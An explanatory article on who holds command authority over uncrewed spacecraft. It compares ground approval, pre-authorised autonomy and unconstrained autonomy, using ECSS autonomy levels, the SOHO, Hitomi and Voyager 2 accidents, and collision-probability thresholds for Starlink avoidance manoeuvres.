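# Human command authority over autonomous spacecraft: ground approval, pre-authorised autonomy and unconstrained autonomy

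## Who commands a spacecraft, and what are the three arrangements?

An uncrewed spacecraft works by carrying out commands. Most are minor. LASP's *Flight Operations*, a page from a University of Colorado laboratory that runs satellites, gives as examples switching an instrument on or off, tilting the solar panels and pointing an instrument in a chosen direction. Other commands fire engines, and a badly timed burn can lose the spacecraft or make it collide with another operator's.

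Command authority is the right and the practical ability to decide what a spacecraft does, and to stop it. The right belongs to the operator, the organisation that controls the spacecraft and answers for it to a licensing state. The ability depends on a radio link, ground staff who understand the spacecraft's data, and an onboard computer that accepts their commands. An operator can exercise this authority one action at a time, hand part of it to onboard software under agreed rules, or, in principle, hand it over without any rules.

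### How a command reaches a spacecraft

*Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes how missions are planned and commanded at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs many of NASA's planetary missions. Scientists and engineers refine a reference plan until the observations they want fit the constraints. Planning software lays the activities on a timeline and helps them check it against the flight rules, the standing limits on what the spacecraft may do. Engineers then turn the timeline into a sequence of commands, check the flight rules again and validate the result. Lead times vary widely between missions. Planners for the Curiosity rover use fresh data to plan the next one to three Martian days. Cassini's planners fixed the trajectory ten years before the main mission at Saturn, had a draft command sequence two years before it, and began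 the last round of revision about 20 weeks before a sequence ran.

The mission operations centre sends the commands as data to a ground station, which stores and then transmits them. For a distant spacecraft, the antenna has a very narrow view. NASA compared it to looking through a soda straw when explaining how it commanded the Jupiter probe Galileo. Controllers had to point the dish precisely, and one of three stations around the world sent the commands.

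The onboard computer checks incoming commands. Europe's space agencies and industry associations jointly maintain a standard for this, ECSS-E-ST-70-11C, and the current edition is ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025). It requires the spacecraft to reject malformed commands on arrival and to let the ground verify whether the others were accepted and executed. Any function that could permanently damage the mission needs two separate commands, such as one to arm a device and another to fire it. A few essential commands, such as those that reset the processor or switch on the transmitter, must be able to pass from the receiving hardware to their target without involving the onboard software. Much of the ground's practical command authority depends on this path, because it lets the ground control the spacecraft when the software has gone wrong.

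Operators load many commands in advance as a list called a stored command sequence, and an onboard scheduler releases each command when the clock, or sometimes the spacecraft's position, reaches a set value. NASA regards planned sequences as typically less risky than commands sent in real time, because planned sequences first go through a long process of debate, testing and simulation, while a controller in a hurry can pick the wrong file or build one with an error.

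Operators also need stored sequences because contact is intermittent. A spacecraft can exchange data with a ground station or relay only during periods called contact windows. A satellite in low orbit crosses one station's sky in minutes. A planetary probe competes with other missions for antenna time and loses contact when a planet or the Sun gets in the way. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), written for a joint group of the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, adds that the number of new spacecraft is growing faster than ground-station coverage. For deep-space missions, ECSS gives a typical figure of ten days of normal work without contact, plus the longest interruption that the Sun causes. It recommends that the spacecraft be able to survive at least as long in safe mode, the minimal state in which it protects its power,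 temperature and communications and waits for instructions.

Fault protection, the onboard software that detects failures and responds without waiting for the ground, usually puts the spacecraft into that state. So every spacecraft of any complexity already does some things without ground approval. The arrangements below differ in how they treat consequential decisions, which are those that can lose the spacecraft, endanger another, harm people, or look like a hostile act to someone else. The distinction between fault responses and consequential decisions is not clean, since a fault response that goes wrong can also lose the spacecraft.

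### One manoeuvre under each arrangement

Under ground approval, people on the ground approve each consequential action before the spacecraft performs it. Under pre-authorised autonomy, the spacecraft acts without further approval, within rules and limits that people approved beforehand. Under unconstrained autonomy, the spacecraft would choose consequential actions without binding prior limits or an effective human override. An override is a ground command that pauses, aborts or replaces an action the spacecraft has planned.

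Suppose a satellite is predicted to pass close to another in two days. Operators call this a conjunction, and they call the estimated chance that the two objects will hit each other the probability of collision, or Pc. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a 2023 paper by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues from NASA, SpaceX and a software supplier, describes how operators are warned. Operators submit ephemerides, which are tables of their satellites' predicted positions with planned manoeuvres included. Every eight hours a US Space Force squadron compares these with the catalogue of known objects. For each close approach it issues a conjunction data message (CDM), which gives both objects' predicted positions and uncertainties at the closest point.

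With ground approval, an analyst reads the CDM and compares the Pc with the operator's manoeuvre threshold, the Pc above which it moves the satellite. Many operators use 1 in 10,000. If the Pc is higher, engineers design a burn and check that it creates no new conjunction. If the other satellite can also manoeuvre, they contact its operator, because two satellites that move independently could still collide. Someone with the authority to approve the burn then does so. The ground team sends the commands in the next contact window, and telemetry, the data the spacecraft sends down, later shows whether the engine fired. If nobody approves the burn, or no window opens in time, the satellite stays on its path.

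With pre-authorised autonomy, people approve a rule in advance, perhaps months before the satellite acts on it. They choose the Pc threshold, the region of orbit the satellite must keep to, and who gives way to whom. The operator uploads the CDMs, and onboard software recomputes the satellite's path. If the Pc is above the threshold, the software selects a burn that satisfies the limits and carries it out, and the satellite sends down the details at a later contact. The burn goes ahead if nobody on the ground does anything, whereas under ground approval it would not. SpaceX's Starlink satellites work broadly in this way.

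Under unconstrained autonomy, the software would not have to follow the threshold. It might weigh the risk of collision against fuel or its mission, using weights that no person had set. It might move the spacecraft, leave it on its course, or do something that nobody had listed as an option. The operator could follow all of this in telemetry and still have no command that would reliably stop it.

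In the literature, spacecraft autonomy mostly means pre-authorised autonomy, the middle of the three arrangements. Hobbs and colleagues describe autonomy as independent decision-making under "bounded and delegated authority" from human operators. Castano and colleagues write that onboard autonomy "transfers aspects of command authority from the ground to the spacecraft", which implies that the ground keeps some authority. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) defines command as a relation in which the superior can override the subordinate's goals or tasks. Under that definition, an operator who can no longer override the spacecraft's goals or tasks no longer commands it, regardless of the terms of its licence.

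### Regions on a scale, function by function

The boundaries between the three arrangements are not sharp. Baker and colleagues describe autonomy as a continuous scale from automating repetitive tasks to complete independence. Others divide the scale into levels. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, review several such schemes, including a ten-level one that runs from full human to full computer decision-making, and a six-level one made for space that runs from "manual" to "autonomous thinking spacecraft".

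However, a single number for a whole spacecraft hides how autonomy varies across its tasks. *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, a study by Jones, Stafford and colleagues for the same US agencies, uses a taxonomy that rates four tasks separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. In the ground-approval case above, software might well do nearly all the acquiring and analysing, and a scheduler might carry out the burn unaided, while a person still makes the decision. The same satellite may also switch to a backup unit without requesting approval, take its pictures from a stored sequence, and wait for a person to approve each engine burn.

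The setting can also change over time. Hobbs and colleagues describe how operators introduced AEGIS, software for planning scientific observations, in stages. They let it work through more and more of the steps of an observation, and allowed it to perform one only after they had come to trust it. Curiosity's fault protection, by contrast, doesn't need permission each time it acts. It checks the rover's state eight times a second during a drive and stops the wheels if a value such as tilt goes out of limits.

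### The European levels, and what they leave out

The ECSS standard contains the most official version of such a scale. Its October 2025 edition, which replaced one from 2008, sets out four levels for executing normal mission operations. The last column below illustrates each level with the avoidance manoeuvre and is not part of the standard.

| Level | Description in the standard | Functions onboard | The avoidance burn |
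|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Execution under ground control, with limited onboard capability for safety issues | Real-time control from the ground; deferred commands for safety issues | Controllers command it during a contact window |
| E2 | Execution of pre-planned operations that the ground has defined | Deferred commands in an onboard scheduler | People approve and load it; the scheduler releases it |
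| E3 | Execution of adaptive operations | Event-based actions and onboard control procedures | A Pc above the threshold triggers a procedure that people approved earlier |
| E4 | Execution of goal-oriented operations | Goal-oriented re-planning | Software re-plans the path to meet its goals and stay below the threshold |

E1 and E2 fit ground approval. An E2 spacecraft may fire its engine days after the last contact, but people chose the burn and its timing, so ECSS counts the ground as the source of any command that the onboard schedule releases. E3 and E4 are forms of pre-authorised autonomy. Even E4, where the software writes its own plan, is not unconstrained autonomy as long as people set the goals, the limits hold and the ground can intervene.

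The levels do not determine whether the ground can intervene. The standard covers this in separate clauses that apply at every level. The ground must be able to enable and disable each autonomous function individually, and in normal modes a function that the ground has switched off must stay off until the ground switches it on again. The spacecraft must report every autonomous action of operational significance. The ground can also force a change of mode that the onboard software forbids, but this voids the safety requirements, and the standard envisages it only in exceptional circumstances, such as shutting a spacecraft down at the end of its life. A spacecraft built to these clauses could not be unconstrained in the sense used here. But each mission tailors the standard, so a label such as "E3" does not by itself prove that the mission kept these clauses.

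The clauses also do not identify "the ground". It could be a controller on a night shift, a mission director who has to be woken first, or a contractor who runs the antennas for someone else. The standard defines authorisation as the right of an authenticated entity to perform a function. This lets a spacecraft reject an outsider's command but does not settle which of the operator's people may stop a manoeuvre. The standard also does not assign responsibility for harm, and an engineering standard for onboard functions would not be expected to. Problems arise when someone mistakes an autonomy level for a description of who is in charge.

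### Computing a manoeuvre and authorising it

In the satellite industry, "autonomous" usually means that planning, decision and execution all happen aboard the spacecraft. Hejduk and colleagues find that usage incomplete and misleading. They argue that when a satellite and its ground node are in regular contact, and especially when contact is nearly continuous, each can get the other's information almost at once, so it makes no difference which one does the calculations. The important factor, in their view, is whether the data behind a decision, and the decision itself, can reach other operators and the organisations that screen for collisions while planning is still under way.

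This argument is persuasive about avoiding collisions, because an operator trying to keep clear of a satellite needs to know where it will be and learns nothing useful from the location of the processor. It does not address authority, however, because where a burn is calculated does not determine who authorises it. Software in a control room can calculate a burn and uplink it without anyone reviewing it, which is pre-authorised autonomy run from the ground. Software on the spacecraft can calculate the same burn, send it down as a proposal and wait, which is ground approval of a calculation done onboard. The six-level space scale that Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues review covers only the first case, with separate levels for reasoning on the ground under human control and reasoning on the ground under autonomous control.

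The computer's location starts to matter for authority when the link fails. A ground computer that loses contact can no longer command the satellite, whereas an onboard computer keeps operating and cannot be overridden until contact returns. Hejduk and colleagues make clear that their claim depends on regular communication, but many spacecraft do not have it.

### Approving actions, supervising, approving rules

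The phrase "human control" covers several ways of taking part in a decision. People can approve each action. They can supervise, letting the software proceed by default while someone watches and can override it. Or they can approve only the rules and find out later what the software did under them.

Supervision is the hardest of these arrangements to classify. It requires a warning before the spacecraft acts, a person who can understand it in the time left, and a contact window for sending an override. If any of these is missing, the supervisor has in effect only approved the rules in advance, even if the procedures still describe a person in control. A satellite can switch between actual supervision and prior approval several times a day as it moves in and out of contact.

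Approving rules or goals is also a different task from approving actions, because it means approving a range of outcomes, most of which nobody will have examined one by one. Castano and colleagues explain that when a spacecraft follows a fixed sequence, operators can predict its state closely and treat a mismatch as a sign of trouble. When it is given goals instead, they do not know in advance which activities will run. Small differences in the spacecraft or its surroundings can lead to drastically different courses of action, all of them correct, and the software can hide a weakening component by planning around it. Castano and colleagues recommend simulating many possible outcomes before approval and adding an "autonomy engineer" to the team to explain the software's behaviour to everyone else. In a design exercise about an imagined tour of Neptune and its moon Triton, operators managed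 to command the spacecraft and interpret its decisions, but they were working with mock-ups of the tools.

The forms can also be combined. NASA and SpaceX planned a nine-month trial, to start in January 2024, in which Starlink and a group of four NASA satellites named Starling would automatically agree which of them should move. Hejduk and colleagues describe the safeguards. The partners agreed the rules first and set the trigger artificially low so that the system would practise on conjunctions that posed little danger. People would monitor the system with "kill switches" and handle any serious conjunction by hand. Operators can be more cautious still by letting software choose an action but not carry it out, which Hobbs and colleagues recommend where time allows.

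### Who bears the consequences

The operator could lose the spacecraft, the service it provides and the money invested in it. Other operators in the same orbits may have to use fuel to avoid it, or plan around it without being able to find out what it will do next. A collision would also leave debris that threatens satellites whose operators had no part in the original decision. Members of the public could lose satellite services they depend on, or be endangered by debris falling to Earth.

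Hobbs and colleagues reproduce a longer list of those exposed when an autonomous system fails. It includes the designer, the regulator, the insurer and "the community", whose safety, property and finances are at risk. The list understandably has no separate entry for the owner of the other satellite, because it was drawn up around a single system and the people who build, buy and use it. In orbit, however, that owner may be the first to suffer. Of the three parties, only the operator can send an override. The other satellite's owner can ask the operator to send one, if the owner knows whom to call and there is still time.

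## What does ground approval cost, and does it catch mistakes?

Ground approval takes time and staff, which simple arithmetic can estimate fairly well. In return, the operator expects the approvers to catch mistakes. That benefit is harder to measure, and most of the public evidence about it comes from accidents.

### From draft to confirmation

An action under ground approval goes through seven steps. The ground team drafts the commands, simulates them, reviews the result, signs off the commands and uplinks them. The spacecraft then executes the commands, and its telemetry confirms what happened.

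Engineers draft a command file, and software checks it straight away. *Command Errors*, an undated set of notes on how ground systems guard against faulty commands, lists the simple checks: whether each command exists, whether it has the right number and type of arguments, whether the values are in range, and whether the mission has cleared the command for use. Rules of the form "never do X in condition Y" are harder to enforce. Software can easily find X in a file, but it may be unable to determine whether Y will hold when the command runs. The notes recommend letting such a check return a third result besides pass and fail, so that somebody follows it up.

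A fixed list of checks can't establish that a file does what its author meant, so the team has to run it somewhere a mistake does little damage. It can use models of the spacecraft's behaviour, models of resources such as power, the flight software on a ground computer, or a duplicate of the flight hardware. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, by Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, proposes simulating twice, in a workflow adapted from the one for NASA's Europa Clipper. A quick, rough simulation runs while scientists and engineers are still negotiating the plan. If the team accepts the results, it runs a fuller simulation and adjusts or drops any goals that cause problems.

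After review, an authorised person signs the file. The signature covers only that version, but files often change late because the spacecraft's predicted state has shifted, someone has spotted a new risk, or the author wants something different. The team can withdraw the file and start again. If the change is small, the team may instead skip some checks and show reviewers only the differences, which helps them concentrate but leaves them relying on an earlier review for everything else.

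A team can also validate a file exhaustively once and approve it for repeated use. *Command Errors* advises attaching a description of the conditions in which the file is safe to use. Approving a file for reuse saves a great deal of work and moves the arrangement some way towards pre-authorised autonomy.

The team then uplinks the commands, and the spacecraft executes them. If it does so out of contact, the team can't learn the result until a later contact window, and then only if somebody looks at the data.

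### Where the time goes

Suppose a spacecraft detects something that needs a decision from the ground. The delay before it acts on the answer is roughly

T = W₁ + d/c + R + W₂ + d/c

W₁ is the wait for a contact window in which the spacecraft can report, d is its distance from Earth, and c is the speed of light. R is the time people take to draft, simulate, review and sign a response, and W₂ is the wait for a window to uplink it. Confirmation takes another d/c, plus another wait if the window has closed by then.

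Signal travel time is the easiest part to calculate. The last column below compares the round trip with an assumed 20-minute review.

| Spacecraft at | Distance | One way | Round trip | Round trip ÷ 20-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geostationary orbit | 35,786 km | 0.12 s | 0.24 s | 0.0002 |
| The Moon | 384,400 km | 1.3 s | 2.6 s | 0.002 |
| Mars, nearest | about 55 million km | 3 min | 6 min | 0.3 |
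| Mars, farthest | about 400 million km | 22 min | 44 min | 2.2 |
| Voyager 2 in August 2023 | 19.9 billion km | 18.5 h | 37 h | 111 |

Signal travel time adds little to the delay of ground approval for spacecraft as far away as the Moon. A geostationary satellite stays above the same point on Earth, so a ground station in view can reach it at any time, and human review accounts for almost all of the delay.

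In low orbit, the wait for a contact window can be far longer than the review. The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi orbited at about 575 km, where a signal from directly overhead arrives in two thousandths of a second. But its main control station could reach it only five times a day, according to the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), an account by the Japanese space agency, JAXA, of how it lost the satellite. The last recorded passes lasted 11 to 13 minutes each. On the night before the loss, the main station's five passes all fell between 20:14 and 03:13. If that pattern repeated daily, a decision made just after the last pass would wait about 17 hours for the next one, and one made at a random moment would wait about six hours on average. Stations in Spain and Australia also tracked the satellite, but by then JAXA was sending commands only from Japan.

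The 1998 emergency on SOHO, a solar observatory run by NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), shows how long the other parts of the delay can be. SOHO is about 1.5 million km away, or five seconds at the speed of light. On 24 June it dropped into safe mode and its telemetry stopped. Sixteen minutes later, controllers declared a spacecraft emergency to get a 34-metre antenna of the Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide system of large dishes. Telemetry returned after another 23 minutes, and the controllers began the recovery 90 minutes after that. Signal travel accounted for a few seconds of a delay of more than two hours. Even so, the joint investigation board, NASA/ESA (1998), concluded that the team had spent too little time assessing the spacecraft before trying to recover it.

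Near Earth, operators can shorten the wait by paying for more antennas, but deep-space missions have fewer options. Since 2002, according to the science magazine Cosmos, only the 70-metre dish at Canberra has been able to communicate with Voyager 2, because the spacecraft is so far south that the Earth blocks the view from the Deep Space Network's two northern sites. Scarce antenna time can also affect how controllers work. SOHO's controllers had packed several days of demanding operations into a continuous sequence with no time in reserve, and the board found that the main reasons were Deep Space Network scheduling and science planning.

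At Mars, the signal's travel time becomes a limit that more money or staff cannot reduce. A 44-minute round trip is unimportant for a plan that a team prepares overnight, but if a fault can destroy a spacecraft in ten minutes, even the shortest round trip takes up most of the time available.

### What the staff cost

The number of decisions matters as much as the time each one takes. SpaceX (2026) reported to the US communications regulator that its first-generation Starlink satellites made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres and its second-generation satellites made 142,015 between 1 December 2025 and 31 May 2026. That is 207,152 manoeuvres in 182 days, or about 1,138 a day, one every 76 seconds.

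If an analyst had to spend 20 minutes approving each manoeuvre, instead of leaving it to software, the work would take about 379 person-hours a day. SpaceX would need 16 analysts on duty around the clock, or 47 eight-hour shifts a day. If each analyst worked five days a week, it would need about 66 people, before allowing for holidays, sickness or training.

The number of analysts needed is proportional to the assumed review time. SpaceX would need four analysts on duty if each manoeuvre took five minutes to review, and 47 if each took an hour. A second signature would double the work if the second person repeated the review. The calculation leaves out proposals that analysts would reject, and it assumes that manoeuvres are spread evenly over the day, although real conjunctions would not be.

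Many operators can afford ground approval of avoidance manoeuvres, which becomes a serious expense only for a large constellation. Starlink satellites averaged roughly 36 to 46 manoeuvres each per year, depending on the generation. At that rate, a fleet of ten would require about one decision a day, which one analyst could handle in a morning.

The collision-probability threshold also has a large effect. SpaceX moves a satellite when the probability exceeds 3 in 10 million, far below the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000. If every manoeuvre required an analyst's time, SpaceX would have a financial reason to move its satellites less often. Human approval could then bring more careful review of each manoeuvre but increase the fleet's overall collision risk.

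Forecasts of savings from automation are easier to find than measurements. *Mission Operations with Autonomy* (Rabideau, Chien and colleagues, 2004), a paper on Earth Observing-1, describes space operations as "extremely labor and knowledge-intensive". Earth Observing-1 was a NASA imaging satellite that tested onboard software for spotting events such as floods and changing the satellite's observation plan. Mission costs fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million a year as a result, according to Chien's figures in the Space.com article *Autonomous Software Improves Data Flow*. NASA Earth Observatory reports that the cost per image fell from about $7,500 to less than $600 with the help of a scheduling tool and SensorWeb, a system that ordered images automatically when it detected activity at a volcano.

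These figures come from people involved in the project, and they don't isolate the effect of removing human approval. Annual costs fell by 56 per cent and the cost per image by about 92 per cent. If the two sets of figures cover similar expenses, much of the fall per image must have come from taking more images. The mission was also automating its ground work. *Strategies and Techniques for Automation as Implemented in EO-1 Flight Operations* (DeHart and Sahin, 2008) describes a cost-cutting programme in the extended mission that NASA approved in December 2001, with a flight operations team of only three people. Most importantly, the onboard software was mainly choosing what to photograph. A badly chosen burn can destroy the satellite, so an operator might reasonably keep paying people to approve burns while automating the choice of pictures, where a mistake wastes only a little time.

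Detailed ground planning adds to staff costs and also wastes spacecraft time. Planners writing a timed sequence don't know how long each action will take, so they allow for the longest duration or the worst performance. *Command Errors* notes that most actions run close to their best case. The spacecraft then sits idle for the rest of the allotted time. Its performance also depends on how well a model on the ground can predict its state.

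### Errors that got through

#### SOHO

SOHO's crisis in June 1998 began with mistakes in stored command procedures. The spacecraft had three roll gyroscopes, which measure how fast it is turning about the axis that points at the Sun. Gyro A controlled the roll in safe mode, and gyro B detected excessive roll. To prolong gyro A's life, the operations team had altered a procedure so that the procedure could switch the gyro off after calibration. The person who made the change left out the command that would have let the onboard software restart gyro A on entering safe mode. A separate error in another procedure made gyro B report 20 times the actual roll rate. This false reading triggered safe mode while gyro A, which safe mode needed, was off.

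The NASA/ESA board found that neither agency appeared to have properly reviewed or approved the altered procedures. The team had verified them on a NASA simulator, but without a line-by-line check of the code or an independent review. Reviewers had only looked briefly at a script that listed procedures by name. The altered procedure had kept its old name, so reviewers could not tell from the list that it now switched off a gyro. The two people on site who knew the spacecraft's design best, from ESA and the manufacturer, did not know the programming language of the procedures. The simulator had also shown problems with the planned timeline, and staff were still trying to explain them while the timeline was running.

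After the first safe mode, the controllers corrected gyro B's setting but did not check gyro A. When they began the recovery, the onboard computer used the output of gyro A, which was not spinning, and fired thrusters to correct a nonexistent roll. This made the spacecraft roll, gyro B detected the motion, and SOHO went back into safe mode. The controllers saw that gyro A read zero while gyro B showed a changing rate. They judged gyro B faulty and switched it off, although the standard procedure called for a formal review board first. SOHO lost control of its attitude, and contact ended about five and a half hours after the first safe mode.

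The board found that checking whether gyro A was spinning at any point in those hours would have prevented the loss. The spacecraft had stored three frames of telemetry from just before it entered safe mode, and the written procedure required the operator to examine them before starting a recovery, but nobody did. The designers had built safe mode to last at least 48 hours so that staff could take their time. By the time the board reported that August, engineers had had some success in recovering the spacecraft.

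SOHO is therefore mostly a case of missing approval, and it can't show that a proper review would have failed. The review of procedure names is more troubling because people did look at the plan, but nothing they were shown could have revealed the error.

#### Hitomi

Hitomi's ground team also omitted a check, and this one would probably have worked. On 25 February 2016, eight days after launch, JAXA and a support company agreed to update the settings for how long each thruster fires, because extending a telescope boom would change the satellite's balance. An employee of the company had to copy numbers from one software tool to another and convert the negative ones to positive, but had never done this job before and did not know about the conversion. Developers had made the tools for their own use and had not written a manual. With the wrong signs, a thruster firing meant to slow the satellite's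 rotation could speed it up.

The company had a simulator for checking such settings. According to JAXA, one employee asked another in conversation to run the simulation but did not make clear that the thruster settings needed verification, and nobody verified them. JAXA did not notice that it lacked the evidence its approval was supposed to depend on, and ordered the upload, which took place on 28 February. When JAXA later simulated the thrusters with the faulty settings, the simulated satellite spun faster until its solar panels broke off. A test of that kind before the upload would very probably have exposed the mistake.

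The faulty settings did no harm for almost four weeks. On 26 March JAXA commanded Hitomi to turn to a new target, and the satellite completed the turn while out of contact with the ground. Its star tracker, a camera that works out the satellite's orientation from the stars, then dropped out briefly while the onboard software was estimating the drift of the gyroscopes. The estimate stuck at a wrong value of 21.7 degrees an hour. The software calculated that the stationary satellite was rotating and turned it to compensate. When the star tracker recovered, its reading differed from the software's estimate of the orientation by more than one degree, so the software rejected the reading, as designed.

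Telemetry showed the abnormal attitude and falling power during three overseas passes, which began at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52. JAXA was using the overseas stations to measure the satellite's orbit and was not monitoring telemetry, and nobody assessed the problem in time. JAXA estimates that the satellite switched to a safe mode that used thrusters minutes after the last pass. The faulty settings then made it spin faster, and it broke up at about 10:37. With the right settings, safe mode should have turned its solar panels to the Sun and left it waiting for commands.

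The designers considered an automatic alarm for star-tracker data that stopped updating, but left it out because they decided that people on the ground could watch for the problem. The operators did not receive adequate instructions for this, so relying on them left the satellite without either an automatic or a human response.

#### Voyager 2

Voyager 2's controllers built a command to make a very fine adjustment to the antenna's pointing. The project manager, Suzanne Dodd, told Cosmos that they found a wrong parameter when they reviewed it and rebuilt the command correctly. The team then accidentally sent the earlier version. On 21 July 2023 the antenna turned two degrees away from Earth, and NASA reported that the spacecraft could no longer receive commands or send back data.

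The reviewers had seen and corrected the error, but they didn't notice that the file going to the ground station was not the one they had corrected. An automatic check just before transmission, comparing the outgoing file with the approved one, could have prevented this with almost no time or effort. The earlier steps would not have caught the mismatch, however thorough they were.

The Canberra dish sent Voyager 2 an instruction to turn its antenna back, using a much stronger signal than usual. The team waited 37 hours to learn that it had worked, and normal communication resumed on 4 August. The mission also had an automatic backup for the human mistake. If the attempt had failed, NASA JPL expected the spacecraft to reset its orientation in mid-October, without needing approval at the time.

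These cases show where the approval procedure is weak, but not how often it catches errors. The faulty parameter in Voyager 2's command became public only because the wrong file went out. Reviewers presumably catch similar errors that nobody writes about, and a fair estimate would need to include those too.

### Approving what software proposes

In these cases, people were checking other people's work. When software proposes the action, the approver is also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny or to overlook a problem because the machine has raised no alarm.

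*Command Errors*, a practitioner's account without measurements, describes a related form of complacency in spacecraft operations. Because an undetected command error can do so much harm, engineers tune their checks to miss as little as possible, which produces many false alarms. Operators get used to dismissing a familiar warning and may dismiss it again after the circumstances have changed. For example, before a software upgrade on the Curiosity rover, ground checks warned that some command sequences were written for the wrong software version. These were false alarms until the rover switched versions, after which identical warnings were correct.

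Approving a long run of good proposals could have a similar effect. If, for illustration, one in 1,000 of the proposed manoeuvres in the Starlink calculation were wrong, an analyst who reviews 24 a shift would see a wrong one about once every 42 shifts, or roughly every two months. If the software improved to one error in 10,000, the analyst would see one less than once a year. Better software therefore gives the reviewer less practice at rejecting proposals, and makes it harder for a manager to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

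People can also trust a machine too little. SOHO's controllers switched off gyro B when its reading was correct. Hours earlier, the same gyro had given a false reading because of its setting, which may have made them readier to believe it was wrong again. That March, they had also responded hastily to a safe mode and recovered without lasting damage, which the board thought had given them false confidence. Whether they trusted the machine too much or too little, people seem to have judged the new reading by their recent experience rather than by the available evidence.

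Better displays might help reviewers catch mistakes. Castano and colleagues suggest grouping simulated outcomes and explaining which circumstances produce them, so that reviewers can spend less time on ordinary plans and more on those that approach unwanted limits. But the grouping software could miss the same problem as the software that proposed the plan.

### What people add

One argument for ground approval is that people may have context the software lacks. Software can check a burn against the limits it has, but it can't account for a change in the mission's purpose or a correction another operator has just phoned in unless someone gives it that information. *Command Errors* argues that even when an autonomous spacecraft takes on some responsibility for its own safety, the ground remains fully responsible for checking that its behaviour matches what the operators intended. People can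 also compare sources that no single alarm combines. SOHO's thruster firings and Sun-sensor readings were inconsistent with gyro A's reading of no rotation, and someone who looked at all three together could have worked out that the gyro had stopped.

Doing nothing by default is also a useful form of caution when the spacecraft is safe while it waits. SOHO's team would have benefited from waiting another day, but Hitomi was in more danger with every orbit. Its reaction wheels, which turn the satellite, had accumulated 112 of the 120 units of momentum they could hold by the last pass before it broke up. A satellite on a collision course is also in more danger the longer it waits. Operators have to know whether the spacecraft is safe while it waits before they can treat delay as the safe option.

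Finally, approval can make a named person responsible for a decision. That person can refuse to approve it and can later explain the choice. On SOHO, many people had some responsibility, but nobody was clearly in charge. ESA owned the spacecraft and was responsible for its safety, while a NASA contractor operated it. NASA had reduced the role of operations director to less than a tenth of one person's time, and the post had changed hands five times. The board recommended that the agencies define who has the authority to decide when a team departs from an agreed procedure. At JAXA, the managers in charge of a satellite's safety had also been responsible for its scientific results. After losing Hitomi, the agency decided to give those two jobs to different people.

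## How does a satellite avoid collisions under rules approved in advance?

An operator that approves an avoidance rule in advance is largely approving one number, the manoeuvre threshold. Software then applies that threshold to thousands of conjunctions without an analyst checking each case for odd results.

### What the threshold measures

Two satellites in low orbit can approach each other at more than ten kilometres a second. Their encounter lasts a tiny fraction of a second, and both paths are almost straight while it lasts. The usual calculation therefore looks only at a plane at right angles to their relative motion and asks how far apart they will be as they cross it. If the uncertainty in their positions is the same in every direction, and much larger than the objects, then

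Pc ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted miss distance, and σ is the combined uncertainty in their positions, expressed as a standard deviation. In the latest edition of its collision avoidance handbook, NASA (2026) accepts two-dimensional calculations for most conjunctions and is validating a three-dimensional method that also covers most of the others.

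Suppose R is 10 metres and σ is 200 metres. A predicted miss distance of 665 metres then gives a Pc of 5 in a million. An operator with the common threshold of 1 in 10,000 would not move its satellite, because Pc reaches that threshold only when the miss distance is below about 450 metres. Starlink's threshold of 3 in 10 million corresponds to about 820 metres, so a Starlink satellite would need to increase the miss distance by about 150 metres. Starlink's threshold is more than 300 times stricter, but the miss distance it requires is less than twice as large, because the probability falls steeply with distance.

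A low Pc can also result from poor tracking. If σ were 20 kilometres, even a predicted direct hit would have a Pc of only 1 in 8 million, below both thresholds. That low figure would reflect the imprecise data and would not show that the satellite was safe. NASA advises operators to check whether the data are good enough to act on, because a burn planned from bad data can make a collision more likely. An operator that approves a Pc threshold therefore also needs a rule for conjunctions with unusable data.

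NASA recommends a threshold of 1 in 10,000 because many operators have settled on it and it has historically balanced safety against disruption to missions. When a satellite moves, NASA wants the burn to reduce the Pc to about 3.2 in a million or less, since further reductions do progressively less to lower the satellite's lifetime risk. An operator following this advice would ignore the conjunction in the example, which has a Pc of 5 in a million, but would not accept a burn that left another conjunction at that level. The stricter target for burns is reasonable because an operator that has already decided to interrupt the mission can usually make the burn slightly larger with little extra effort.

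Ignored risks accumulate. If a satellite goes through n independent conjunctions and ignores a collision probability of p each time, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 conjunctions the results are:

| Pc ignored each time | Chance of at least one collision in 1,000 conjunctions |
|---|---|
| 3 in 10 million | 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300 |
| 5 in a million | 0.5%, or about 1 in 200 |
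| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5%, or about 1 in 10 |

A threshold that suits one satellite may be too loose for a fleet of ten thousand. A single satellite might take decades to meet 1,000 conjunctions at these levels, but a large fleet can meet that many in a day. If all 207,152 of Starlink's manoeuvres in the half-year to May 2026 had been responses to a Pc of 5 in a million, ignoring them would have meant about one expected collision. This is only an illustration, because SpaceX's filing does not give the actual spread of probabilities.

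### How a Starlink satellite decides

SpaceX first sets each satellite's intended position. While a satellite climbs from its launch orbit, it plans its own burns to follow a master trajectory that SpaceX has uploaded. Once in service, it must stay inside a small "control box", which fixes its position relative to the rest of the constellation. Hejduk and colleagues reported in 2023 that SpaceX had tightened these boxes as the constellation matured, and that satellites often made small corrections every day.

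About every ten minutes, the onboard software recalculates the satellite's position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours. If the satellite is predicted to leave its box, the software plans one or more burns to keep it inside. It then checks the resulting path against the CDMs that SpaceX has uploaded. If the path is too risky, the software alters it and checks again until it passes. The satellite sends the details to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity.

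Before a burn, a satellite's software needs data on objects near the new path as well as the current one. SpaceX gets this data by having the US Space Force screen an unusually large volume around each satellite, which produces CDMs for many objects that would not come close on the current path. Together, these CDMs give the software a snapshot of the catalogued objects nearby, which it can use to test a fairly large change of course.

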